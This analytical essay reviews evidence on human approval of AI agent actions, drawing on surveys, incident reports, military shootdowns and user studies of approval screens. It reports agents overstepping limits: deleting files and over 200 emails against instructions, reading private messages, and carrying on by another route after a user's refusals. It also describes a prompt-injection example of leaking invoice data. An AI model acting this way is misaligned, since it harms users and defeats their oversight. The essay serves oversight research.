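Anthropic has also compared how much harm occurs with manual approval and with automated review. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action and how severe the harm was, on a scale from 0 to 10 where 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested.

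The direction of this result is plausible, because the automated reviewer also caught many more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's tester study. The size of the gap is much less certain.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 100 of every 10,000 manually approved sessions and 263 of every 10,000 automatically reviewed ones. Each group then has about 6.3 seriously harmful sessions per 10,000, and the two methods are equally safe. If the systems flag both groups at the same rate, manually approved sessions are seriously harmful more often. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates, or the number of sessions needed to work out a margin of error. With 1,000 flagged sessions in each group, the difference would be far too large to be due to chance, but with 100 in each, it would be about six seriously harmful sessions against two.

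Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic's advice may have influenced the choice. When it introduced automated review, Anthropic warned that it did not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. People who followed that advice would have used manual approval for their production work, where a mistake is most likely to reach level 7. The gap at lower levels suggests this isn't the whole explanation, though Anthropic doesn't say whether those levels include the same severe cases.

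Using a model as the grader could bias the comparison in the same direction. If the grader resembles the automated reviewer, it may miss the same kinds of harm. Harmful actions that the reviewer let through would then go uncounted, making automated review look safer than it is. Having people grade a sample of sessions without knowing which mode each session used would help settle this.

Even if the gap is real, it doesn't measure how well people judge prompts. A user in manual mode who has allowed all Python commands gets no prompt when a Python program deletes a database, whereas automated review suspends such broad rules. The figures therefore compare two ways of running the agent, including the shortcuts people take, which is the relevant comparison for choosing a default. An employer who wants to know whether attentive reviewers would do better than software needs the harm rate for actions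 that someone saw and approved.

### Reports of damaged and leaked files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports about agents that misused their access to files. ("YOLO mode", from "you only live once", is a nickname for running an agent without approval prompts.) Most came from software projects' public issue trackers, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 programs. Only 158 describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing any damage.

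Zhong and colleagues listed user review as a cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision, so at least six reports fit both descriptions. Model failures were a cause in 168 reports, and failures of the software that runs the agent's commands in 218, so at least a third of the reports must have more than one cause.

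The two kinds of review failure need different remedies. A clearer prompt can't help someone who has turned prompts off. One user of Cursor, a programming agent, disabled its protection against deletions to let it clear up duplicate files, and Cursor later deleted 90% of the project. Closer attention, in turn, would help little with a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, because the danger is in the script, not the command. The two problems may also reinforce each other. Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. This is plausible, but a collection of failures can't show how many people kept reading such prompts.

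The reports also can't show how often reviewers fail. People rarely post about a dangerous command they refused, and nobody knows how many prompts the people who filed these reports had answered. People who complain to a software maker may also leave out their own careless approvals. The 31 cases of uninformative prompts are therefore better evidence of how review goes wrong than of how often it does. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers analysed only 100 reports by hand. An AI agent then labelled the whole set, and the researchers reviewed its output.

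Among the reports of harm or demonstrated attacks that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved at least some permanent loss. In another 29%, recovery took substantial effort, for example from backups. These percentages probably overstate how often damage is permanent, because people who can quickly restore a file have little reason to write about it. But the reports show that version control, which programmers usually rely on to recover lost work, doesn't cover work the user hasn't yet saved to it or personal documents elsewhere on the computer.

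### What developers choose to read

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It*, asked people directly how they answer approval prompts. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers:

| Statement about approval prompts | Share who chose it |
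|---|---|
| I read them carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I check the file they name | 31.8% |
| I focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |
| I check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| I check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

(The statements are paraphrases.) Many respondents seem to glance at a request to decide how closely to read it. This saves effort and works when the danger is visible at a glance. It fails when a dangerous command has a familiar name, such as the `npm run analyze` that most players of the approval game let through. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests all looked similar. It is unclear from the interview whether this was habituation or a deliberate decision.

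People may stop reading altogether when they face a deadline. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and reading nothing, then testing the result and shipping it. Another often approves requests without much thought when in a rush. This is closer to the blind guessing that Heitz describes than to a quick decision on partial evidence. Testing afterwards can reveal a broken program but not necessarily a leaked file. Even without a deadline, approval prompts can use up the time an agent saves, and one practitioner complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

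These practitioners care whether an action can be undone because that determines how much harm a mistake would do. In the survey, 69.2% said they were less likely to allow an agent to delete files, 23.4% would never allow it, and 56.1% would never allow administrator access. One interviewee asks the agent why something should be deleted and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it personally, with backups in case of error. Signal detection theory supports much the same policy when failing to catch a dangerous action would do serious harm.

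The policy depends on people recognizing which actions can't be undone, and they may be better at this for deletions than for leaks. Nearly everyone in the survey (98.1%) was more willing to allow read-only access. Reading a file changes nothing, but it gives the agent the contents, which the agent can send anywhere in a later step. Most respondents also said they would never give an agent sensitive data. A reviewer can hold both views and still approve a request to read an ordinary-looking settings file that contains a password. Players of the approval game made this kind of mistake far more often than they approved an obviously destructive command.

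Some practitioners read carefully but could not judge what they read. One developer in Dhanorkar's study shipped a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Others said they had to trust the agent when it used a library they didn't know. More time or a stricter attitude would help these reviewers only if it led them to learn the language or library, or to ask someone who knew it.

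The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues seldom watched their agents work. The researchers suggest this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that were quick to finish and easy to check. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. People who now leave agents running for hours may watch them more, or may be even less able to follow what happens.

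A refusal doesn't always stop the agent either. One of Salerno's interviewees denied several requests while using Codex to fix a fault. The agent then stopped asking and carried on using a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it respected the refusals. In a case like this, a log would show several harmful actions as blocked even if the agent had achieved the same harmful result another way.

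### Memory and unnoticed failures

Interviews are good evidence of why people say they skip prompts and which shortcuts they know they take, but poor evidence of how often they read prompts or what problems they catch. In Salerno's survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. The two answers may describe the same behaviour, so neither percentage is a reliable measure of reading. The respondents came mostly from professional contacts and online groups, so people with strong views on permissions may be over-represented.

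Mittal and colleagues tested how well people remember what agents have done. They asked 73 experienced users to describe a time when an agent had let them down, and only 36 described a specific failure of that kind. The researchers then showed each person five written scenarios and asked whether the same thing had happened to them. How many people recalled a type of failure unaided had almost no relation to how many recognized it from a scenario (a correlation of −0.06). Of the 16 people who read about an agent that flattered its user, 13 said they had experienced this, but nobody in the study had mentioned it when first asked.

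Counts of online complaints were no better a guide, with a correlation of 0.03. Redditors described 276 cases of agents taking consequential steps without asking and 81 of agents asking unnecessarily. These counts may mostly reflect what people find worth posting, such as a deleted database rather than a needless question, so they aren't good evidence that people want more prompts.

The scenarios could only help participants remember failures they had noticed. Participants tended to expect more severe types of failure to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 types). They rated the exposure of private information among the most severe, and only one of the 14 people asked about it reported experiencing it. Such exposure may be rare, or some of the other 13 may have approved a leak without finding out.

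## Accidents and near misses with a human in the final position

Users can describe only the failures they noticed, but after a serious accident, investigators can sometimes recover what was on the screen of the person who made the final decision and how long that person had to look at it. Some of the most detailed records concern missile crews, who may have only minutes to approve a launch. When a crew shoots down an airliner or a friendly aircraft, the launch it approved is the dangerous action it should have refused.

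### An airliner labelled as a fighter

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard that the aircraft might be a threat. For most of that time he was directing a gun battle with Iranian speedboats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks in the control room.

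Rogers had reasons to expect an air attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, the shared military and civilian airport from which the airliner took off, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. Over the previous month, American ships in the area had issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But these counts don't reflect overall traffic, because crews mostly challenge aircraft that already look suspicious. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one air traffic centre in the region in one week that July.

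The false identification began at the console of the officer responsible for identifying aircraft. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the console stayed set to receive signals from the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. It picked up a military identification code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and he announced a possible F-14. Another crew member then labeled the airliner's symbol "F-14" on the large screen that the captain used. The ship's computer had recorded only a code of the type that airliners send, though military aircraft can also send it.

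The large screen could show that label but not the aircraft's current altitude. The smaller console displays did show altitude, and the airliner was climbing throughout, but in the last minute an operator repeatedly called out that it was descending. Rogers's adviser on air defence passed this on without checking the display in front of him. Another officer had earlier jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this, but the label didn't change.

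Medical experts who advised the investigators suggested that the operator's reports of falling altitude were a case of "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. The investigators also thought he might have confused altitude with range, which was falling. Better training in questioning assumptions might help with scenario fulfillment, and a clearer display might help operators tell altitude from range.

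Rogers also treated the aircraft's failure to answer repeated radio warnings as evidence of an attack. It was evidence only if an airliner would probably have answered. The warnings didn't make clear which aircraft they were for, and the investigators thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy with air traffic control to monitor the emergency frequency.

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft during the same few minutes, and its captain judged that it was no threat. His reasons included its path relative to his ship, its lack of radar signals, and an F-14's limited ability to attack ships. He could therefore reach the right conclusion without rejecting the F-14 label. But he wasn't in a gun battle, and the aircraft wasn't flying straight at him, so the comparison doesn't show that he would have done better in Rogers's place.

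### One minute to trust a symbol

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the American crew of a Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming directly at them. The system had also sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and received no reply, most likely because of a power failure that the airmen couldn't see.

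The Patriot software classified objects as missiles very broadly, using criteria based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than the known threat from Iraq. The crew had trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but not to identify false alarms. An Army briefing, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), also found that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened Patriot officers' ability to track everything else in the air.

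Unlike the officers on the Vincennes, the Patriot crew could see almost no evidence that contradicted the label. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace, and they hadn't loaded the codes for a second method of identifying friendly aircraft. Waiting would probably have helped, because the British inquiry concluded that the system would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the same delay could have killed the crew if the target had been a real missile.

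The label was also less reliable than it seemed, because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Department of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days, compared with nine ballistic missiles that Patriot crews engaged. If the software had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false labels alongside nine true ones, and nearly a third of its missile labels would have been wrong.

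In April, a Patriot crew shot down a US Navy F-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. The Defense Science Board described the Patriot's operation as "largely automatic" and recommended giving operators more control. More control would help only if operators also had information beyond the system's classification. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that American investigators found the crew who shot down the Tornado had followed the existing rules and hadn't been negligent.

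### Reasons to doubt an alarm

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the night shift at Serpukhov-15, a Soviet early-warning bunker, on 26 September 1983. Sweeney's *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (2022) recounts that the satellites reported one American nuclear missile, then more, until there were five. Petrov's duty was to alert his superiors. HistoryBrief's *The Man Who Saved the World* says that his screen showed the word "LAUNCH" and that he had roughly 23 minutes. That figure seems to be based on how soon the missiles would have landed. If so, he had less time to make his report.

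Tension was high because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner 25 days earlier. Petrov nevertheless correctly reported a false alarm. The warning system showed five missiles, but he had learned to expect hundreds in an American attack. He needed that knowledge from outside the system to see why five was suspicious. Ground radar also had not confirmed the launches, and as a separate source it was unlikely to repeat a satellite's mistake.

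The common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is disputed. It assumes that Soviet leaders would have launched on a warning alone. Sceptics argue that the Soviet Union had organized its forces mainly to survive an attack and retaliate afterwards, so a false warning would probably not have led to a launch. Petrov also wasn't quite in the final position, because others would have decided how to respond. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) dates the story's popularity in Western media to 1993, ten years after the event. Accounts differ on how much he relied on reasoning. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* describes a gut feeling that something was wrong.

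The three cases don't show that people should generally trust their own judgement over the machine's. On the Vincennes, the crew was wrong about the aircraft's altitude, which the computer had recorded correctly. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's data alone. Petrov's reasoning would also have led him to dismiss a real attack that began with five missiles.

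A more useful difference is that Petrov had a specific idea of what an attack would look like, and the alarm didn't match it, whereas the expectation on the Vincennes was compatible with almost anything the aircraft did. Admiral William Crowe, the most senior American officer, defended Rogers by pointing out that an attacker might fly in an airliner's corridor and send a civilian code. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes Crowe as saying that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft hadn't come to join the fight. Hardly anything on the screen could have given him that evidence in time.

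A reviewer of an AI agent's commands can form a specific expectation too. If she knows that a test suite should run without network access, she has a reason to stop when the agent requests access, regardless of the accompanying description. If she has only a general feeling that the agent is reliable, she can't check the request against anything.

### The agent that was told to wait

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw to look through her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to." The agent deleted more than 200 messages without asking. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which she ordered it to stop. She wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

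Barrientos, in *Meta AI Safety Expert Loses Control of Her Own AI Agent*, attributes the failure to context compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent's software condenses the earlier parts of a long session, and in this case the instruction to wait was lost. Yue had come to trust the agent because it had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. If Barrientos is right, she learned little about this danger from those weeks, because the smaller inbox may never have reached the model's text limit.

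Yue's case is sometimes taken as a failure of human approval, but nobody asked her to approve anything. Three different failures can let an agent do damage when a person is supposed to confirm its actions:

- **Wrong approval:** the prompt appears and the reviewer allows a dangerous action. Her sensitivity and criterion matter here, as do the time and information she has.
- **Missing prompt:** the action runs without a prompt, so the reviewer's skill makes no difference.
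- **Late stop:** the reviewer recognizes the danger, but the harm is done before her command takes effect.

In the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns, people approved actions they should have rejected. Yue's agent deleted e-mails without asking her first, and she stopped it late. She recognized the deletions as wrong as soon as she saw them, so better training or a clearer warning would have saved little. Her request for confirmation was a text instruction, which the model could lose. If the e-mail software had blocked every deletion until she clicked a button, the agent would have needed her approval even after it lost the instruction.

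Stopping an agent too late is a particular risk for experienced users who let it run and interrupt it when something looks wrong. If an agent deletes ten messages a second, a user who needs 20 seconds to reach the computer loses 200 messages.

Prompts can also be missing because the user chose not to have them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports results from one simulated working day for participants who had set their own rules. The agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond what these participants had asked for. They had approved 133 of them at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically because their rules allowed it. This split is weak evidence about other settings, because participants had chosen to be asked in 114 of their 140 rules. With more permissive rules, more of the unwanted actions would have run without a prompt.

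### Why accidents don't give an error rate

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen. The Vincennes case shows that an experienced officer can miss contrary evidence even when it is on the display in front of him. But one case can't show how often this happens, and even a complete list of accidents gives very different rates depending on what the number of accidents is divided by.

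The published figures on the two Patriot shootdowns don't measure how often crews missed the system's errors. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the shootdown rate as 18% of engagements, which matches two friendly aircraft out of eleven targets. The rate was about one in 20,000 when measured against all coalition flights. It is smaller still when measured against the opportunities Patriot batteries had to observe friendly aircraft, which the Defense Science Board estimated in the millions. Calculating the crews' miss rate would require knowing how often the system wrongly labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile and left the decision to a person. If crews held their fire in two other such cases, they caught half of the errors, and if they did so in 198, they caught 99%.

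Correct refusals rarely leave much of a record. Few people remember that American ships challenged seven Iranian F-14s in the weeks before the Vincennes fired. Petrov's refusal became famous because the possible consequences were dramatic. Yue's story spread partly because of her job, and Fortune (2026) reports that for one day she was the most talked-about person at Meta. An office worker who lost the same number of e-mails would probably have attracted little attention.

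Hindsight makes the right answer look more obvious than it was. Anyone who knows that Flight 655 was an airliner will notice its steady climb and the call of "possible COMAIR". If it had been an F-14, the same person might blame Rogers for waiting, since he had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off until the aircraft was about ten away. Even experts with the same recordings disagreed about which mistakes mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it settled the decision. Both were judging their own forces, so their views on blame deserve more caution than the recorded data.

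Memory can be wrong even about simple facts. Several of the ship's crew remembered the aircraft at 7,000 to 8,000 feet when the ship fired its missiles, and one said he couldn't get the figure of 7,800 feet out of his mind. The recordings show that it was at nearly 13,000 feet and climbing. The investigators concluded that 7,800 feet was its altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. The ship's report to its superiors had given that altitude and described the aircraft as descending. Without the recordings, this might have remained the official account.

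## Tests of approval screens for AI agents

An approval prompt can leave out the decisive fact, just as the captain's large screen on the Vincennes left out the aircraft's altitude. Zhong and colleagues complain that prompts show commands rather than their effects on the user's files, and that a dense one-line command can be hard to interpret. Several research groups have built screens that show the reviewer more information or have her decide at a different time, and have tested them on people.

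### Showing where a file came from

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the outside auditor. The agent follows instructions planted in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is ordinary. The request is forbidden only because the agent put the raw rows in the file several steps earlier.

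This example comes from Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They call such a case a cumulative violation. A local violation, by contrast, is evident from the request itself, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient. They compared four screens, with 20 volunteers using each:

- **Bare prompt:** a short description of the action.
- **Exact arguments:** the same, plus the precise details of the action, such as the file and the recipient.
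- **Full log:** all of that, plus the user's original restriction and a list of the agent's earlier steps in time order.
- **Consequence screen:** the same facts as the full log, rearranged. The restriction comes first, the steps that matter stand out, and a statement above the buttons gives their combined effect.

In the invoice example, the reviewer reads in the statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. The statement doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the transfer with the restriction.

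Each volunteer judged 12 requests, six of them dangerous. The table gives the results, with d′ and c calculated from the pooled answers for each screen. Workload is the average score, from 0 to 100, on a standard questionnaire.

| Screen | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests approved | d′ | c | Median time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 66 of 120 (55%) | 110 of 120 (92%) | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16.3 s | 27 |
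| Exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43%) | 108 of 120 (90%) | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 s | 32 |
| Full log | 39 of 120 (33%) | 105 of 120 (88%) | 1.60 | 0.35 | 38.6 s | 44 |
| Consequence screen | 29 of 120 (24%) | 103 of 120 (86%) | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33.2 s | 43 |

People who saw more information approved 33% of dangerous requests, compared with 55% for people who saw less, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But Hossain and colleagues don't say that they assigned people to the screens at random, so more careful people may have ended up with the more detailed screens.

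It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from better judgement. Even if we treat all the decisions as independent, which exaggerates the precision, the rise of 0.52 in d′ from the first screen to the last has a margin of error from about zero to 1.06. The fall of 0.57 in c is more certain (0.30 to 0.84), but nearly half of it follows from the rise in d′, which moves the midpoint from which c is measured. The rest reflects a greater readiness to deny harmless requests, a finding based on 17 false alarms compared with 10.

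If reviewers kept these rates over 1,000 prompts, ten of them dangerous, using the consequence screen instead of the bare prompt would lead them to catch about three more dangerous actions and wrongly stop about 58 more harmless ones. Going by the median times, they would also spend nearly five more hours deciding, or about an hour and a half per extra danger caught. That would be worthwhile to prevent a leak of a customer database, but not to save a folder that someone can rebuild in ten minutes. The rates probably wouldn't hold, though, because people deny less often when dangers are rare.

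The first two screens also left out the user's restriction. People who used them still caught about half of the dangerous requests, so many of those requests probably looked suspicious on their own. The full log added both the restriction and the history, so the study doesn't show which of them helped. A screen that adds only the restriction would be worth testing, because the restriction fits on one line and would be much faster to read than a dozen log entries.

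### The same facts in a better order

The full log and the consequence screen present the same facts, so comparing them tests whether the arrangement of the facts matters. People approved 39 dangerous requests with the log and 29 with the consequence screen. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence screen, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. A study would need about 455 dangerous requests per screen, nearly four times as many as this one had, to detect a gap of the observed size four times out of five.

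The evidence that people decided faster with the consequence screen is slightly stronger. They took about 5.4 seconds less than with the log, with an interval that just excludes zero (0.1 to 11.0 seconds). Their workload was about the same. The statement seems to save people some of the effort of working out what happened, but they still have to read the evidence.

The consequence screen did not help people catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps. They approved 7 of 30 with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a chain that runs through several files, and they propose a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation instead. The result justifies another test, but 30 cases per screen are too few to draw a conclusion.

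A consequence screen also needs software that works out the consequence. Here, a monitor does this by recording the agent's actual calls and ignoring the agent's description of them. When the agent writes a new file, the monitor treats it as derived from every file the agent read to make it, even if the agent copied nothing sensitive. The statements shown to volunteers were correct by design. In a separate test without people, the monitor detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations, and 51 of 80 when part of the record was missing. When the monitor misses a violation, a reviewer who has learned to rely on the statements may do worse than one who never had them. Hossain and colleagues recommend a study with deliberately wrong statements, which would measure this danger directly.

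### Clearer traces and misplaced confidence

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people who return to a finished task and must decide whether the agent got it right. The agent was Magentic-UI, an experimental system from Microsoft that operates a web browser. It gives the user a trace, which is a record of its plan, actions and reasons, with screenshots.

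In their first study, 12 employees of a large technology company worked with the agent on several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had failed to find the youth price and made an estimate, and only three of the six participants noticed. Another participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held only two.

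The researchers then tried three kinds of summary on 12 people, most of whom had taken part before. People recognized 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of what a correct answer required, together with the assumptions the agent had made. Each format came with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. But people's explanations point to a weakness of the flowchart. They often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable ("the steps it followed from the plan seem logical"), although a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly.

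In the third study, a controlled comparison, twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with a version that added the checklist, the assumptions and links to the evidence. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants made 35 correct judgements out of 48 (72.9%) with the ordinary trace and 37 out of 48 (77.1%) with the new one.

That small gain of two correct judgements came from participants rejecting fewer right answers, not from finding more errors. Only one set of counts fits the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues publish for each type of judgement. In it, participants found 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the ordinary trace and 13 of 24 with the new one.

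When participants found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new trace and 271 seconds with the old one. With 13 cases on each side, that difference could be chance. More worryingly, when they missed an error, they rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new trace and 3.6 with the old one. This difference is only just larger than chance would readily produce, but if it is real, it matters because someone who is sure of a wrong judgement has little reason to look again.

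The extra confidence may have arisen because the checklist made the agent's mistaken claims more convincing. The researchers filled it in by hand, following the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick beside it.

The consequence screen had the opposite effect on confidence. Hossain and colleagues compared people's stated confidence with whether they were right, and the two matched more closely with the consequence screen than with the log or either of the other two screens. This may be because the consequence screen took its facts from a separate record instead of from the agent. The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove this, but designers can check where a summary's facts come from before they work on its layout.

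Participants in the controlled study could also open a browser and do the task themselves, and many did. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have reduced the difference between the two versions. People would rarely do this in ordinary use, so a good trace might help more than it did here, and a misleading one might do more harm. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude from their study of misplaced confidence that people need help recognizing when the evidence they have can't support the conclusion they are about to draw.

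### Rules set in advance

A person could also decide which actions to allow before the agent starts work, when nothing is waiting for her answer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, by Ting Yan, tests this with 113 people who had no professional background in software. They all supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent handled e-mail and a trip to the airport. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were part of the assigned task and seven went beyond it, which Yan calls overreach. For example, the agent tried to post publicly that the user was travelling and to read the user's private messages.

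One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand, letting eight run and passing ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

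| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who were asked to review every action blocked 60% of the overreach and denied about 6% of the actions that the task needed. These rates give a d′ of about 1.8, very close to the hypothetical reviewer's at the start.

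The rules did worse, almost entirely because of how participants answered the prompts that remained. Participants chose "ask" for four rules in five, so 199 of the 245 overreach actions in their group still reached a prompt, and they approved two thirds of these. If they had approved only 40%, as the group that saw every action did, their group would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than that group.

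Selection may partly explain the higher approval rate. Someone who would never let an agent read private messages could choose "never" and so remove her denials from the prompts. But selection can't explain the whole difference. Even if everyone would have denied every overreach action that a rule settled for them, the group's approval rate would have been 54% (133 out of 245), still well above 40%.

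The way Yan recruited people does not explain the difference either. The software first assigned participants to the three groups at random, but Yan later recruited more people for the rules group alone to bring its size closer to the others. Among those recruited before this, the rules group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the first group (95% interval 10 to 40 points), compared with 20 points in the full sample, though this check includes only 16 people from the rules group.

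Setting rules seems to have made people more willing to approve actions. They may have felt that the rules had already dealt with the serious risks, or that choosing "ask" was careful enough. Yan didn't test either explanation. People in all three groups felt highly in control, so their impressions didn't reflect that the rules had protected them less.

Participants also approved some actions they had rejected in principle a few minutes earlier. Before the task, they had judged example actions. In 56 cases, a participant in the rules group had answered "never" to an example and then met the same action at a prompt. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases. An agent's request in the middle of a trip may seem more reasonable than the same action in a questionnaire, and sometimes it is, but that is also when saying yes is easiest.

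A "never" rule avoids this problem, but it also blocks useful actions. The 16 "never" rules stopped 31 overreach actions and 11 that the task required. But the task never required reading private information, so a "never" rule for it would have stopped all overreach of that kind without blocking anything useful. Only 10 of 35 people chose one, though people couldn't know when they set the rule that the task wouldn't require private information. Yan suggests narrower rules that the software proposes after repeated decisions, such as allowing messages to one recipient but still asking about new ones.

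Overreach isn't always dangerous, either. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Between 84% and 100% of people who saw it approved it, and many of them probably found it helpful. If we leave out the call, people who reviewed every action blocked 68% of the overreach, and people with rules still approved 61% of what they saw.

The rules reduced the number of prompts and saved about 44 seconds of answering, but setting them took about 31 seconds. The saving would grow over a longer day. The automated review produced about as few prompts. People spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with 8 seconds when they saw every action, but they didn't block more overreach. Fewer prompts didn't bring better decisions in either group, at least in an 11-minute session with no real money or messages.

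### Fewer dangerous actions or better corrections

An approval system can prevent harm by leading the agent to attempt fewer dangerous actions or by helping the person stop the ones it attempts. Suppose an agent attempts a harmful action in 20 of every 100 tasks and its user stops half of them, so ten go through. Halving the attempts would cut that to five, and so would raising the share the user stops to 75%. If a study reports only how many harmful actions went through, readers can't tell which of these effects the system had.

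Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four ways of dividing work between a person and an agent, with 48 participants on live websites. The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions people faced more reliably than it affected how well they corrected them. When people worked from a plan, the agent took problematic actions less often, but people's success in stopping those that still occurred didn't improve to the same degree.

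One explanation is that agreeing on a plan settles questions the agent would otherwise guess at, but doesn't make people more attentive later. Another is that planning removes the problems that are easiest to spot. The remaining problems would then be harder to catch, so people's success rate could stay level even if they had become better at spotting problems. Planting the same problematic action under all four strategies would distinguish between these explanations.

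Participants reported that whether they stepped in depended both on the controls they had and on whether they recognized that a risky moment called for their judgement. Chen and colleagues conclude that involving people as much as possible is not enough for effective oversight, and that the system must also bring decisive moments to their attention in time.

### Questions before the button works

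None of these screens requires people to show that they have understood the action. Sabri, a computer security teacher, has adapted a comprehension check for this purpose from the short tests teachers use during lessons. Before approving a high-risk action, a person must answer what is about to change and what the risk is.

*Stop Pressing 1*, which Sabri presented at the security conference DEF CON 34, describes the design of a pilot study in high school computer science classes. The study compares an ordinary confirmation with two checks. In one, the student types a prediction of what the agent is about to do. In the other, the agent writes the questions. The planted dangers include hidden changes to a command's settings, misleading summaries and swapped software packages. The study measures both how often students catch these dangers and how often they flag harmless requests, which few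 studies of AI agents do. Sabri has not yet published results.

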